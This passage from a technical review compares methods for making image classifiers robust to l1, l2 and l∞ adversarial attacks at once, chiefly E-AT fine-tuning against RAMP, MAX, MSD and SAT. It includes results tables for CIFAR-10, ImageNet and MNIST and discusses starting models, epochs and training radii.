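When trained from scratch on MNIST, E-AT reached a union accuracy of 50.6% and SAT 53.9%. The E-AT runs varied by almost four points, so that difference alone would not mean much. The results for individual norms are clearer. E-AT was seven points better than SAT on l∞ and matched it on l1, but got 56.4% against SAT's 65.7% on l2, where the formula implies that protection may fall short.

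They then raised the training radii to 0.33 and 14, which increases the hull radius to 2.16, and fine-tuned an l2-robust network with E-AT for five epochs. Union accuracy rose to 56.2%, higher than SAT's, and l2 accuracy was 65.9%. Some of that l2 robustness must come from the starting network rather than the larger radii. Training from scratch with the larger radii lowered union accuracy.

MNIST is also an awkward test because the l1 attacks used in training can be too weak there, and E-AT relies on those attacks for its l2 robustness. Tramèr and Boneh found that l∞ training on MNIST produces networks whose first layer filters out pixel values below a threshold. A large change to one black pixel can still exceed the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks miss it.

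Jiang and Singh provide a cleaner case on CIFAR-10, where they kept the standard l1 and l∞ radii, which give a hull radius of 0.614, and varied the l2 radius. The figures are percentages after fine-tuning an l∞-robust ResNet-18.

| l2 radius | l2 accuracy, E-AT | Union accuracy, E-AT | Union accuracy, RAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 75.3 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| 0.75 | 58.1 | 40.4 | 42.9 |
| 1.0 | 49.0 | 40.2 | 42.9 |
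| 1.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |

At radii of 0.75 and 1.0, the l2 target is already beyond the hull radius, but union accuracy barely changes because robustness is still lowest against l∞. At 1.5, it is lowest against l2, and E-AT does not train on l2 attacks. RAMP, which trains on l2 attacks at this radius, has 5.4 points higher union accuracy. MAX, which also has l2 attacks available, reaches 36.6%, so the advantage seems to come from the l2 attacks rather than from anything specific to RAMP. The advantage comes with lower clean accuracy, 74.9% for RAMP compared with 80.2% for E-AT. When Jiang and Singh trained from scratch, the gap in union accuracy widened, with E-AT at 25.5% and RAMP at 37.1%.

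E-AT fails here outside the conditions it was designed for, since a radius of 1.5 is almost two and a half times the formula's limit.

### Checking the radii

Before leaving l2 out, multiply the l1 and l∞ training radii and compare the product with the square of the l2 target. Training on the two extremes is reasonable if

ε1 × ε∞ ≥ ε2²

provided that neither ball contains the other. On CIFAR-10 the product is 0.38 and the squared target is 0.25, so l2 can go. On ImageNet both are 4, which is a borderline pass. On MNIST they are 3 and 4.

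If the product falls slightly short, somewhat larger training radii may be enough, as on MNIST, but they don't fix a large shortfall. Covering an l2 radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 without changing the l∞ radius would require raising the l1 radius from 12 to about 72, so it makes more sense to train on l2.

With a large l2 radius, it may be better to drop a different norm. Jiang and Singh choose their pair by training a network on each norm separately and keeping the two norms whose networks do worst against attacks in the norm they were trained on. At an l2 radius of 1.5, this selects l2 and l∞ and leaves out l1. RAMP then reaches 50.2% on l1 without training on it, about two points less than E-AT, which trains on l1.

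The product rule is conservative. With an l∞ radius of 2/255 and the other two radii at their standard values, the hull radius is only 0.31, below the l2 target of 0.5. E-AT still reached 66.7% on l2 after fine-tuning, and MAX reached 66.2%. A failed check is therefore a reason to compare against a run that includes l2. Even if the check passes, the network still needs testing with an l2 attack, because the guarantee only covers linear classifiers.

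## What does a robust model gain and lose in a few epochs?

Three epochs of E-AT raise the union accuracy of an l∞-robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 7.7% to 42.2%. Most of the gain comes from l1 robustness, which the starting network almost entirely lacked. The network loses about four points of l∞ accuracy and one point of clean accuracy. Training from scratch with E-AT for eighty epochs gives practically the same union accuracy, 42.4%.

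### Five methods on a small network

Croce and Hein fine-tuned this network with each of the five methods, using five random seeds per method. The last column gives the union accuracy of the same architecture trained from scratch, averaged over three runs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union | Union, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting network | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | |
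| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

The methods end within two points of each other. MSD, MAX and E-AT are too close to rank, since the E-AT runs alone vary by 0.8 points. SAT and AVG are one to two points lower and lose the most l∞ accuracy, 4.6 and 4.8 points compared with 2.9 for MAX, probably because they spend two thirds of their training on l1 and l2 attacks. MAX trains mostly on l∞ attacks, but its clean accuracy ends 1.5 points below the starting network's. MSD loses the same amount of clean accuracy, while AVG gains half a point.

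The l∞ accuracy matters most here because it limits the union accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly under all three kinds of attack. After E-AT, the network has 44.3% l∞ accuracy and 42.2% union accuracy, so only about 2% of images are classified correctly under l∞ attacks but misclassified under another kind. Extra l1 robustness would therefore hardly raise the union accuracy. The network's 48.1% l∞ accuracy before fine-tuning is a rough ceiling on union accuracy for this architecture.

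Fine-tuning and training from scratch reach similar union accuracies but balance the norms differently. With E-AT, fine-tuning gives 48.7% accuracy on l1 and 44.3% on l∞, compared with 53.0% and 43.0% from scratch. The differences are larger with SAT, at 47.4% and 43.5% after fine-tuning compared with 54.0% and 40.7% from scratch. After three epochs, the network still favours l∞, the norm it was first trained on. This helps union accuracy on CIFAR-10, where l∞ accuracy is the limiting factor, and may explain why fine-tuned SAT and AVG networks slightly beat those trained from scratch. MAX and MSD already favour l∞, so they don't benefit from this bias and end 1.3 to 1.8 points behind their from-scratch versions.

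### Larger networks on CIFAR-10

A short run makes it practical to add robustness to more norms in networks that would take a lot of compute to train on several norms from the start. Croce and Hein fine-tuned five public l∞-robust models with E-AT for three epochs each. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width, and an asterisk marks models trained with extra images.

| Starting network | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
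| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.6 → 49.3 | 63.7 → 71.8 | 8.5 → 51.2 | 8.5 → 46.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2019)* | 59.1 → 52.6 | 65.7 → 74.7 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 8.0 → 48.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2020)* | 62.9 → 53.9 | 67.2 → 76.0 | 10.8 → 56.9 | 10.8 → 50.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16* | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |

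After fine-tuning, the largest network had the best union accuracy reported at the time. It correctly classified 512 of 1,000 test images under all three attacks, up from 81. Its l1 accuracy of 58.3% was close to the previous record of 60.3%, set by a small network trained only on l1. Its l2 accuracy of 78.2% was 3.5 points below that of the same architecture trained only on l2.

But 113 fewer images now withstand l∞ attacks, a loss of about a sixth of the original l∞ robustness. The loss tends to grow with the strength of the starting model, from 4.9 points for the ResNet-50 to 11.3 for the WideResNet-70-16. Of the two models that share the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, the 2020 model begins 3.8 points ahead on l∞ and finishes 1.3 points ahead on l∞ and 1.4 points ahead on the union. Much of a model's advantage in l∞ robustness seems to disappear when it has to resist l1 attacks as well.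 Someone who is sure that attackers will stay inside the l∞ ball is better off not fine-tuning such a model.

A WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch reached a union accuracy of 46.4% with E-AT and 47.4% with MAX. Both fine-tuned versions exceed these figures, but only they used extra training images, so the comparison is weak evidence that fine-tuning a large network is better than training one from scratch.

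### One epoch on ImageNet

Croce and Hein knew of no earlier ImageNet model robust to several norms. They produced such models by running a single epoch of E-AT on each of two ResNet-50 networks and two small vision transformers, DeiT-S and XCiT-S.

| Starting network | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
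| ResNet-50 (2021) | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |

One pass through the training images gave the older ResNet-50 an l1 accuracy of 24.0%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.8 to 8.1 points, more than on CIFAR-10. Some of that loss depends on the method. SAT left the same ResNet-50 with 59.4% clean accuracy and 19.4% union accuracy, while E-AT's clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower and its union accuracy 2.3 points higher.

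The newer ResNet-50 follows the same pattern as the two WideResNets. It starts 6.9 points ahead of the older ResNet-50 on l∞ and 5.3 points ahead on clean images, but after one epoch of fine-tuning it leads by 0.9 points in union accuracy. The transformers keep more of their advantage. When trained only on l∞, both had good l2 accuracy but around 3% l1 accuracy. After fine-tuning, XCiT-S has the best result in every column.

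After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the networks are least robust to l1 attacks, not l∞ attacks. This is partly due to the chosen radii, since a smaller l1 radius would have made a different norm the weakest. Even so, the best of these networks fails on almost three-quarters of images when the attacker can choose the norm.

### One epoch, three epochs, fifteen

Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the l∞-robust ResNet-18 with E-AT for longer on CIFAR-10. Each result comes from a single run, so the three-epoch row differs slightly from the averages above.

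| Epochs | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 68.0 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 43.1 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 44.6 | 68.7 | 50.4 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 44.9 | 69.2 | 51.0 | 42.8 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 69.5 | 52.1 | 43.2 |

Clean accuracy falls to 82.3% after the three-epoch run, but passes its starting value by ten epochs and reaches 84.6% at fifteen. Accuracy under l1 attacks also keeps rising. Accuracy under l∞ attacks stays about three points below its starting value however long the run. The large first updates therefore seem to lower clean accuracy only temporarily, while the drop in l∞ accuracy seems to be a real tradeoff for covering the other norms.

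Union accuracy gains about two points between three and five epochs and then stops moving, because l∞ limits it. The differences among the four longest runs are smaller than the usual spread between random seeds. After five epochs, further training mostly buys clean and l1 accuracy. (Croce and Hein compare the final 43.2% with 43.3% for MAX trained from scratch, but their own table lists MAX at 44.0%.)

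Each row comes from a separate run with its own learning rate schedule. A fifteen-epoch run uses each of its three learning rates for five epochs, so stopping it after three epochs would not reproduce the second row.

On CIFAR-10, one epoch of fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain in union accuracy and most of the loss in l∞ accuracy. The ResNet-50's union accuracy rose from 5.0% to 42.8% after one epoch and to 43.4% after three, while its l∞ accuracy fell by 4.3 points in the one-epoch run and 4.9 in the three-epoch run. Clean accuracy was 84.8% after one epoch and 86.2% after three. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein also tried three epochs on an l2-robust ResNet-50, and every accuracy was 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than after one.

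Much longer training risks robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained networks for 100 epochs on l1 and l∞ attacks, one norm per batch. The union accuracy of their ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 20.2% at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 7.8% at the end, and that of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 40.4% to 35.1%. The fifteen-epoch fine-tuning run shows no such decline, but Croce and Hein generally kept the most robust checkpoint when they lowered the learning rate in steps, which would hide a late fall.

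### The 2024 reruns

The original figures for large CIFAR-10 models come from attacking 1,000 test images with two versions of APGD. With that sample size, a union accuracy of 51.2% has a 95% margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. Jiang and Singh reran E-AT on several of the same starting networks to compare it with RAMP, and tested the resulting models with the full AutoAttack on every test image.

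| Data | Starting network | l1, 2022 | l1, rerun | Union, 2022 | Union, rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 45.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 |
| | WideResNet-34-20 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 (2019)* | 54.0 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 47.9 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 (2020)* | 56.9 | 56.0 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| | WideResNet-70-16* | 58.3 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (2019) | 24.0 | 18.8 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
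| | XCiT-S | 28.4 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 23.4 |

The rerun reproduces the CIFAR-10 results, with every difference in union accuracy within the margin of error. The WideResNet-70-16 has a slightly higher union accuracy in the rerun. The only larger difference is in the l1 accuracy of the ResNet-50, which is 3.9 points lower. Its clean accuracy in the rerun is 89.6%, down from 90.7% before fine-tuning.

On ImageNet, the rerun scores 3.9 points lower than the original for the ResNet-50 and 3.3 points lower for XCiT-S. Almost all of the gap comes from l1 accuracy, which is 5.2 points lower for the ResNet-50 and 4.6 points lower for XCiT-S. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy is 58.2% in the rerun and 58.0% in the original, and its l∞ accuracy is 26.9% against 27.3%. XCiT-S does better in the rerun on clean images, l∞ and l2. Chance is unlikely to explain the l1 gaps, because the standard error of the l1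 accuracy would have been about 1.4 points even if the original tests had used only 1,000 images.

Several differences between the experiments could be responsible:

| | Croce and Hein | Jiang and Singh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks in testing | two versions of APGD | full AutoAttack |
| ImageNet batch size, ResNet-50 | 256 | 64 |
| ImageNet batch size, XCiT-S | 192 | 64 |
| Starting learning rate, ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
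| Starting learning rate, XCiT-S | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

The training settings could explain the rerun's different results for XCiT-S. The rerun made three times as many updates per epoch, but each was a fifth as large, so by a crude count the weights could move only about 60% as far from the starting network. A network that moves less should keep more l∞ robustness and gain less on l1, which is what happened. This explanation fails for the ResNet-50, where the rerun made four times as many updates at half the size. The weights could move twice as far, yet l1 accuracy was again lower. Jiang and Singh list one set of ImageNet settings, presumably used for both RAMP and E-AT, and settings that suit one method may not suit the other.

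The attacks could also differ in strength. AutoAttack includes both versions of APGD, so it finds at least as many adversarial examples as they do. Croce and Hein argue from earlier tests that APGD alone gives accurate results on adversarially trained networks, and the close agreement for the large CIFAR-10 models supports this. But an ImageNet input has almost 50 times as many values that an l1 attack can change, so the agreement might not hold there. Running both sets of attacks on the same weights would show whether it does. The original l1 figure for XCiT-S is still attainable under the stronger test, since RAMP gets 30.0% on that test.

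In another rerun, Jiang and Singh trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from scratch with E-AT and measured a union accuracy of 44.0%, below the published 46.4%. This time most of the shortfall was in l∞. The original code for that experiment was not public, so unpublished training details may account for part of these gaps. For ImageNet, it seems safest to expect one epoch of E-AT to give a union accuracy of 18% to 22% on the ResNet-50 and 23% to 27% on XCiT-S.

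Even a careful AutoAttack evaluation gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because it counts every image that the attacks failed to break as robust. Scionis and colleagues combined attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 defences. Their l1 combination was at least as effective as AutoAttack on all 13 with a budget of 12,000 passes through the network, and on eight with 4,000 passes. They measured effectiveness over a range of perturbation sizes, so the result doesn't show how many points accuracy would fall at a single radius, but it suggests that published l1 accuracies, and the union accuracies that depend on them, are somewhat too high.

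### The effect of the l∞ radius

Union accuracies can be compared only at the same radii. Jiang and Singh also fine-tuned the l∞-robust ResNet-18 with E-AT at other l∞ radii, keeping the l1 and l2 radii at 12 and 0.5. The row for 8/255 repeats the average from Croce and Hein.

| l∞ radius | Clean | l∞ | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 86.5 | 74.8 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| 4/255 | 85.9 | 61.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
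| 8/255 | 82.7 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| 12/255 | 75.5 | 30.8 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| 16/255 | 68.7 | 20.7 | 42.1 | 20.5 |

Halving the standard radius raises union accuracy by almost 15 points. Halving it again adds only one more point, because l1 is then the bottleneck. Doubling the standard radius cuts union accuracy roughly in half and lowers clean accuracy by 14 points. A small ResNet-18 at 4/255 therefore scores higher than the stronger WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255.

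### The best results by late 2026

The highest published union accuracies at the standard radii still appear to be from 2024. RAMP reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, both by briefly fine-tuning an l∞-robust network. The table compares these results with the E-AT reruns and the best results from Yan and colleagues' 100-epoch runs.

| Data | Network | Training | Clean | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
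| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16* | RAMP, 3 epochs of fine-tuning | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| | WideResNet-70-16* | E-AT, 3 epochs of fine-tuning | 89.6 | 51.6 |
| | WideResNet-34-10 | l1 and l∞, 100 epochs | 78.8 | 40.6 |
| | ViT-L | l1 and l∞, 100 epochs | 69.9 | 32.5 |
| | ViT-B | l1 and l∞, 100 epochs | 66.4 | 29.6 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S | RAMP, 1 epoch of fine-tuning | 66.0 | 29.1 |
| | XCiT-S | E-AT, 1 epoch of fine-tuning | 68.4 | 23.4 |
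| | ResNet-50 | l1 and l∞, 100 epochs | 56.0 | 20.2 |

Yan and colleagues aimed to compare optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, rather than to set a record. Their best WideResNet result came from sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly and needs two backward passes per update. On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 reached a union accuracy of 20.2% on 2,000 test images after a hundred epochs, about what an l∞-robust ResNet-50 reaches after one epoch of fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the paper does not state its ImageNet radii clearly.

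On CIFAR-10, the transformer ViT-L scores below ResNet-18 despite being far larger, with about 303 million weights. Transformers trained only on l∞ do, however, keep more robustness to l1 attacks than convolutional networks. ViT-B kept 32.6% accuracy under l1 attacks, compared with about 8% for the ResNet-18, so adding l1 to ViT-B's training raised its union accuracy by just 1.5 points. Transformers compare better with convolutional networks on ImageNet, where a transformer has the best result.

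Other results from 2026 are hard to compare directly with these. *Robust CurveMoE* uses a mixture of experts, a network that sends each image to some of several specialised parts. It reports higher union accuracy than MSD on two datasets with a hundred classes each: 18.2% against 15.2% on CIFAR-100, and 39.7% against 35.8% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) report that RoME, another mixture of experts, beats earlier multi-attack training in both union and clean accuracy, so RAMP may no longer lead among networks of equal size. *S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on the statistics of the weights. It reports the best union accuracy for a ResNet-18 at two non-standard sets of radii, one with an l∞ radius of 2/255 and the other with an l2 radius of 1.5.

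Guaranteed robustness is much lower. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, use a method called CURE to train networks so that a proof can rule out every attack in the union for a given image. CURE reaches 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These figures are lower bounds on robustness because they count only images with a proof, whereas AutoAttack gives upper bounds.

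No one seems to have reported union accuracy for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and often serves as the image encoder in multimodal language models. Researchers have fine-tuned its image encoder for robustness, but against l∞ attacks. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) combines a robust text encoder with a robust image encoder and limits the image attacks to l∞. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the usual CLIP encoder with several robust image classifiers, which were also trained against l∞ attacks, at 4/255. Other l∞-trained ImageNet models have little l1 robustness, so these encoders may not resist l1 attacks either.

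The records also provide little evidence of what fine-tuning could do with current starting models, because the WideResNet-70-16 behind the CIFAR-10 figures dates from 2020 and XCiT-S from 2022. Better candidates for ImageNet have existed for some time. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced the first layer of vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. After training on l∞ alone, this change improved robustness to l1 and l2 attacks even more than robustness to l∞. Such a network would have less to learn during fine-tuning, though so far an initial advantage in l∞ robustness has been much smaller after fine-tuning than before it.

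## Must the starting model already be robust, and to what?

Brief fine-tuning works much better on a model that is already robust. On CIFAR-10, three epochs of E-AT bring a ResNet-18 to a union accuracy of 39% to 41% if it is already robust to attacks in one of the three norms, but only to 29.8% if it was trained normally. The choice of initial norm matters less, changing union accuracy by two or three points.

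### Starting from an ordinary network

Croce and Hein ran E-AT on four ResNet-18 networks with different earlier training. In separate runs, they gave the ordinarily trained network more epochs. Each row shows one run's results in percent.

| Starting network | Epochs | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l∞-robust | 3 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 68.0 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| l2-robust | 3 | 85.4 | 40.6 | 69.8 | 48.7 | 39.1 |
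| l1-robust | 3 | 83.5 | 40.3 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 40.1 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 50.1 | 38.5 | 29.8 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 70.6 | 33.8 | 55.2 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 75.4 | 37.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 36.9 |
| Ordinary | 15 | 76.0 | 40.2 | 61.6 | 49.2 | 40.0 |

The ordinary network has the highest clean accuracy before fine-tuning, 94.4%, and the lowest afterward. At first both attacks succeed on every image, so E-AT picks l1 and l∞ about equally often, and the network has to learn both kinds of robustness from scratch in fewer than 1,200 updates.

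After fifteen epochs its union accuracy is 40.0%, about what the l1-robust and l2-robust networks reach in three, and 2.4 points below what training from scratch with E-AT reaches in eighty. It was still improving, gaining 3.1 points between the ten-epoch and fifteen-epoch runs, whereas the l∞-robust network levelled off after five epochs. Clean accuracy recovers less well, reaching 76.0%, which is 8.6 points below the l∞-robust network after the same number of epochs and about six points below a network trained from scratch.

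Starting from a non-robust model may still make sense for someone who has no robust one, because the l∞-robust network needed a full adversarial training run before its three epochs of E-AT.

### An earlier claim that ordinary models are enough

*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) reported much better results from ordinary models. They were fine-tuned for ten epochs on l∞ attacks alone, with a learning rate that starts low and falls quickly at the end. A workshop version of the paper gives the exact schedule, in which the rate rises in equal steps from 0.0001 to 0.0005 over the first five epochs, then halves every epoch. The low start is meant to let the network learn the attacked images without forgetting the natural ones, and the fast decay is meant to leave it little time to overfit.

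On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned WideResNet-28-10 reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under attack. The figures listed for full adversarial training, 87.3% and 45.8%, are from a different network. On ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255 (half the usual one), fine-tuning took 32 hours and reached 43.0% robust accuracy, while full adversarial training took about 280 hours and reached 45.0%.

The test is the weak point because, as Croce and Hein note, it was a single run of 20-step PGD, which can easily miss adversarial examples. Jeddi and colleagues assumed that a model that resists PGD also resists every other gradient-based attack, but the AutoAttack results from earlier that year had already contradicted this.

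Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, repeated this kind of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 using 20 epochs and tested it with PGD and AutoAttack.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | from scratch | 84.4 | 48.8 | 43.7 |
| | fine-tuned from ordinary | 83.9 | 51.4 | 45.5 |
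| WideResNet-34-10 | from scratch | 86.4 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| | fine-tuned from ordinary | 87.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 |

AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks by five to six points. Their lead over networks trained from scratch shrinks by about a third but remains. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern under AutoAttack, with 45.4% against 44.2% on a ResNet-18 and 48.7% against 44.0% on a WideResNet-34-10.

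The networks trained from scratch could probably be better, because Zhou and colleagues report the last epoch of every run, and long adversarial training tends to overfit by then. Croce and Hein kept the best checkpoint, and their ResNet-18 trained from scratch on l∞ reached 48.1%, more than either fine-tuned ResNet-18. This comparison is loose because the test attacks and network details differ. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on l∞ alone is a reasonable low-compute method, but the evidence that it beats careful training from scratch is weak.

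The E-AT results from an ordinary start may be poorer because E-AT splits its batches between two norms and because the runs were shorter. The learning rate schedule may also matter. Suzuki and colleagues started at 0.025 and stayed close to that for ten epochs, while a three-epoch E-AT run divides its rate by ten after the first epoch. That schedule suits a network that needs a small correction, but an ordinary network has much more to learn. No one seems to have tried E-AT on an ordinary model with a schedule that lowers the learning rate more slowly.

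Some of the loss in clean accuracy is also avoidable. Suzuki and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network's representation of an attacked image close to the ordinary network's representation of the clean image. For the first ten epochs, they also replaced attacked images with randomly noisy ones whenever the representation drifted too far. On the WideResNet, clean accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.2% and robust accuracy from 48.7% to 50.2%. They tested only l∞ attacks.

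### Raising the radius gradually

Fine-tuning an ordinary model may also work poorly if the attacks are at full strength from the first batch. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using six ordinary networks and five small datasets with classes the networks had not been trained on. At an l∞ radius of 4/255, a Swin transformer took more than 30 of its 50 epochs to start learning to classify aircraft, and finished with 7.7% clean accuracy.

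Their remedy is to train without attacks for 12 epochs, increase the attack radius steadily until epoch 37, and keep it at full size for the rest. With this schedule, the same transformer reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy. When the radius jumped straight from zero to full size, accuracy collapsed and stayed low unless the jump came early. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fine-tuned directly with E-AT also goes straight from zero to the full radius. It recovers, but slowly, so a gradual increase seems worth trying, although three epochs leave little time for one.

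Ngnawé and colleagues also ran the experiment on adversarially pretrained networks. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on three of the datasets. Caltech contains images of everyday objects, and the other two contain images of different aircraft and car models. The attack was APGD with only ten steps, so the figures may be somewhat high.

| Starting network | Radius | Aircraft | Caltech | Cars |
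| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | full from the start | 4.5 | 61.5 | 43.2 |
| Ordinary | raised gradually | 38.0 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary, CLIP | raised gradually | 50.7 | 52.7 | 74.1 |
| Robust | full from the start | 62.0 | 67.1 | 68.4 |

The robust network scores 11 points higher on aircraft and almost 6 points higher on everyday objects. On cars, the CLIP network scores almost 6 points higher than the robust one, without any earlier adversarial training. Good ordinary features can therefore sometimes make up for missing robustness. Jeddi and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet, though under their weak attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained with about a billion extra images reached 50.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 43.0% without those images.

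New classes also make fine-tuning harder because the last layer, which turns features into class scores, starts out random. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) argues that a robust pretrained model is necessary and that the starting values of this layer also matter. On Caltech, adversarially training the last layer alone gave more robustness than the other fine-tuning methods compared. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that training this layer adversarially before the rest of the network raised robust accuracy on a dataset of dog breeds by an average of 23.6 points at the smaller of two radii and 11.7 at the larger. A model that keeps its classes and only has to learn a new norm already has a trained last layer, which may partly explain why three epochs are enough for it.

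Robust pretraining also has theoretical support, at least in a simple setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining makes them optimally robust on new tasks, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do even with unlimited data. Because the result is about new tasks, it doesn't explain which norm the starting model should be trained against.

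### Which norm to start from

Croce and Hein fine-tuned each of the three robust ResNet-18 networks with all five methods for three epochs. The table shows union accuracy averaged over five seeds.

| Method | l∞-robust start | l1-robust start | l2-robust start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT | 41.0 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| AVG | 40.6 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| MAX | 42.2 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| MSD | 42.6 | 41.5 | 39.0 |
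| E-AT | 42.2 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Starting from the l∞ model works best with every method, and starting from the l2 model works worst. Croce and Hein attribute the l∞ model's advantage to l∞ being the hardest of the three threats on CIFAR-10. This is plausible, since a ResNet-18 trained only on l∞ resists just 48% of l∞ attacks, while those trained only on l1 or l2 resist about 60% and 69% of attacks in their own norms. If l∞ robustness takes longest to learn, a network that already has it needs less training.

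The same reasoning doesn't explain why l1 comes second. Before fine-tuning, the l2-robust network has higher l∞ accuracy than the l1-robust one, 29.8% against 22.0%, and slightly higher union accuracy. After E-AT, their l∞ accuracies are almost equal, at 40.7% and 40.5%. But the initially l1-robust network still has higher l1 accuracy, 55.3% against 49.5%, and its union accuracy is only 0.2 points below its l∞ accuracy, compared with 1.3 points for the other network. Starting with robustness to the second-hardest threat therefore seems to help as well.

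Anyone who cares more about clean accuracy than union accuracy may prefer to start from the l2-robust model. With E-AT, this gives 85.8% clean accuracy, 3.1 points higher than starting from the l∞-robust model, but union accuracy is 2.8 points lower.

### Does the hardest threat make the best start?

The other comparisons by Croce and Hein are less controlled. All the results below come from fine-tuning with E-AT for one epoch on ImageNet, five on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10.

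| Data and network | Hardest norm | Union accuracy by start | Limits of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | l∞ | l∞ 43.4, perceptual 42.3, l2 41.7 | single runs |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | l∞ | l∞ 51.2, l2 49.7 | single runs |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | l1 | l2 23.1, l∞ 22.6 and 21.7 | no l1 start; larger l2 training radius |
| MNIST, small network | unclear | l2 56.2 | no other start; larger l1 and l∞ training radii |

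Both large CIFAR-10 networks fit the explanation, although a gap of one or two points on 1,000 test images is weak evidence on its own. On the ResNet-50, the gap also shrinks with longer training: the l∞ start leads the l2 start by 3.1 points after one epoch and by 1.7 after three. The starting model's norm may therefore affect how quickly the network learns more than how robust it can become.

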